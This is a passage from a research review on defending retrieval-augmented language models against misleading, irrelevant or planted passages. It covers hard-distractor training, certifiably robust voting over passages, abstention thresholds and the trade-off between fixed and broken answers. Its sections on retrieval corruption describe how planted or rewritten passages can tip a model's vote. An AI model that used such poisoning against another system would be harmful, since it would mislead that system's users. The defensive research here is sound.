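| reranked search results | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 75.1 | 51.2 |
| hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 | 21.6 | 71.2 | 50.4 |

Training on hard distractors raised overall accuracy by up to 7.5 points compared with training on ordinary search results. The largest gain came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement was on questions whose passages lacked the answer. The model apparently learned to rely on its memory, which lowered its accuracy by 3 to 4 points on two collections when a passage did contain the answer. On the other two collections it lost at most half a point. A third of the test cases were produced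 by the same procedure as the hard training examples, but Amiraz and colleagues also report major gains on questions whose ordinary search results lacked the answer.

This training mostly teaches a model to ignore unhelpful text, which is different from teaching it to recognize when a relevant passage is false. Other training methods make models more faithful to their context. *When Context Misleads* describes one such method, Context-DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It would presumably help with a private definition and hurt with a false web page, for the same reason as context-aware decoding.

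Ordinary training to follow instructions does not seem to solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested models before and after this training by adding meaningless text to their questions. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy without the added text rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the average loss among its worst-affected tenth of questions grew from 24.5% to 40.7%. For Qwen3.5-9B, that loss grew from 13.7% to 21.3% while accuracy barely changed, so having more right answers to lose can't explain the whole increase.

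### Answering from each passage separately

If one false passage can sway the answer to a prompt with ten, a system can stop it from touching the other nine. In 2024, Xiang, Wu and colleagues, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed splitting the passages into groups, having the model answer from each group on its own, and combining the answers. The simplest version, for multiple-choice questions, gives each passage one vote. No attacker can then change the result if

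winner's votes − runner-up's votes > number of planted passages

The votes here come from the genuine passages that would remain in the search results after planted passages pushed out the lowest-ranked ones. Suppose five of these passages lead the model to answer that Everest is the highest mountain, and three lead it to answer K2. One planted passage can only narrow the score to 5 to 4, so Everest still wins whatever it contains. Two can tie the score at 5 to 5, so the guarantee fails. An attacker who can rewrite a genuine passage is more dangerous, because one edit can move a vote from Everest to K2 and tie the score at 4 to 4.

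Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer, keep those that occur in enough of the answers, and have the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. Another method adds the next-token probabilities from the separate groups. Since no probability can exceed 1, a planted passage has only limited influence on the sum.

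On one set of questions about recent news, the system got 71% right when no passage was false, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that it would stay right whatever an attacker planted. This is a worst-case figure, so attackers could not necessarily overturn all the other answers. The main tests assumed one planted passage among ten. Known kinds of attack succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

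The guarantee assumes that good passages outnumber bad ones, which is reasonable for a few planted pages but not for a popular falsehood. The assumption also fits private definitions poorly. If nine clauses use the word "Trademarks" and one defines it, a model that reads each clause alone will probably apply the usual meaning nine times and outvote the definition. Larger groups of passages let the model combine information, but each false passage then affects a larger share of the votes.

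More recent systems combine passages in more refined ways. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several random sets of three passages from the top eight and combines their numerical representations instead of counting answers. In its default test, one of the eight passages is false, so 35 of the 56 possible sets (62.5%) exclude it. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also seeks a provable guarantee, using what it calls geometric consensus.

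Combining separate views can lower accuracy when the text is correct. *When Context Misleads* tested MADAM-RAG, which uses several model agents to resolve conflicts between documents. The method raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 42.0% to 63.0%, but lowered it on SQuAD, where the passages are correct, from 94.2% to 61.0%. Voting over repeated answers to one unchanged prompt has little effect on accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a vote over three such answers scored about the same as a single answer on both correct and incorrect passages, because every answer came from the same text.

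### Abstaining and reasoning for longer

A system that can't tell which source is right can decline to answer. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above w / (1 + w). This threshold is 50% when w is 1 and 90% when w is 9. The probability is hard to estimate, because a model's stated confidence is of little use for detecting a wrong definition. The abstention rules that Setiawan tested either let many misled answers through or withheld many right ones.

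Abstaining works better as a step in a larger procedure. Xiang and colleagues tell the model to write "I don't know" when a group of passages contains nothing relevant. Such groups then add no keywords to the count, so the answer depends more on the relevant passages.

More reasoning reduces the instability that irrelevant text causes, up to a point. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with gibberish, GPT-5.4 was much more stable with low reasoning than with none, and its stability came close to GPT-5.5's. Raising reasoning from medium to high did not reduce the losses on either model's worst-affected questions. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, the loss on its worst-affected tenth of questions fell from 19.7% to 6.4% for exam questions, but only from 11.8% to 7.6% for short factual ones, where there is less to work out.

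High reasoning effort eliminated most of GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. These remaining errors are more like the ones a bad definition causes. If the prompt defines toxicity too narrowly, careful reasoning may only make a model apply that definition more consistently.

### How many fixes a remedy can afford to lose

A model that ignored all added text would never suffer a break, but it would lose every fix as well. Ignoring the text at random on a share g of the questions shrinks both in proportion:

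change in accuracy = (1 − g) × (fixes − breaks) / n

Distrusting the text indiscriminately therefore lowers accuracy whenever the text helps more often than it harms. A useful remedy must prevent more breaks than it loses fixes, and how hard that is depends on the text. The table applies this to Wu and Xiao's counts. Its last column gives the largest share of fixes that a remedy could lose without lowering accuracy if it prevented every break.

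| Added text | Fixes | Breaks | Share of fixes it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| source definition, invented vocabulary | 209 | 6 | 3% |
| paraphrase, Reddit glossaries | 171 | 58 | 34% |
| source definition, real contracts | 163 | 83 | 51% |
| self-written definition, invented vocabulary | 86 | 79 | 92% |
| self-written definition, Reddit glossaries | 82 | 117 | all of them |

Few tests of remedies count both the answers corrected and the answers spoiled. Wu and Xiao do so, question by question, for definitions added to search results. Lee and colleagues also count both, but they take the corrected answers from altered passages and the spoiled ones from true passages. *When Context Misleads* and Amiraz and colleagues report accuracy separately with good and bad text, which shows the trade-off but not which answers changed. Xiang and colleagues likewise report accuracy with and without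 an attack. Cao and colleagues' no-degradation rate covers only spoiled answers, so it has to be read alongside their accuracy figures.

The same remedy can help one system and harm another. With self-written definitions on the invented vocabulary, a check that blocked every break but rejected one fix in ten would save 79 right answers and lose about 9. With source definitions, it would save 6 and lose about 21.
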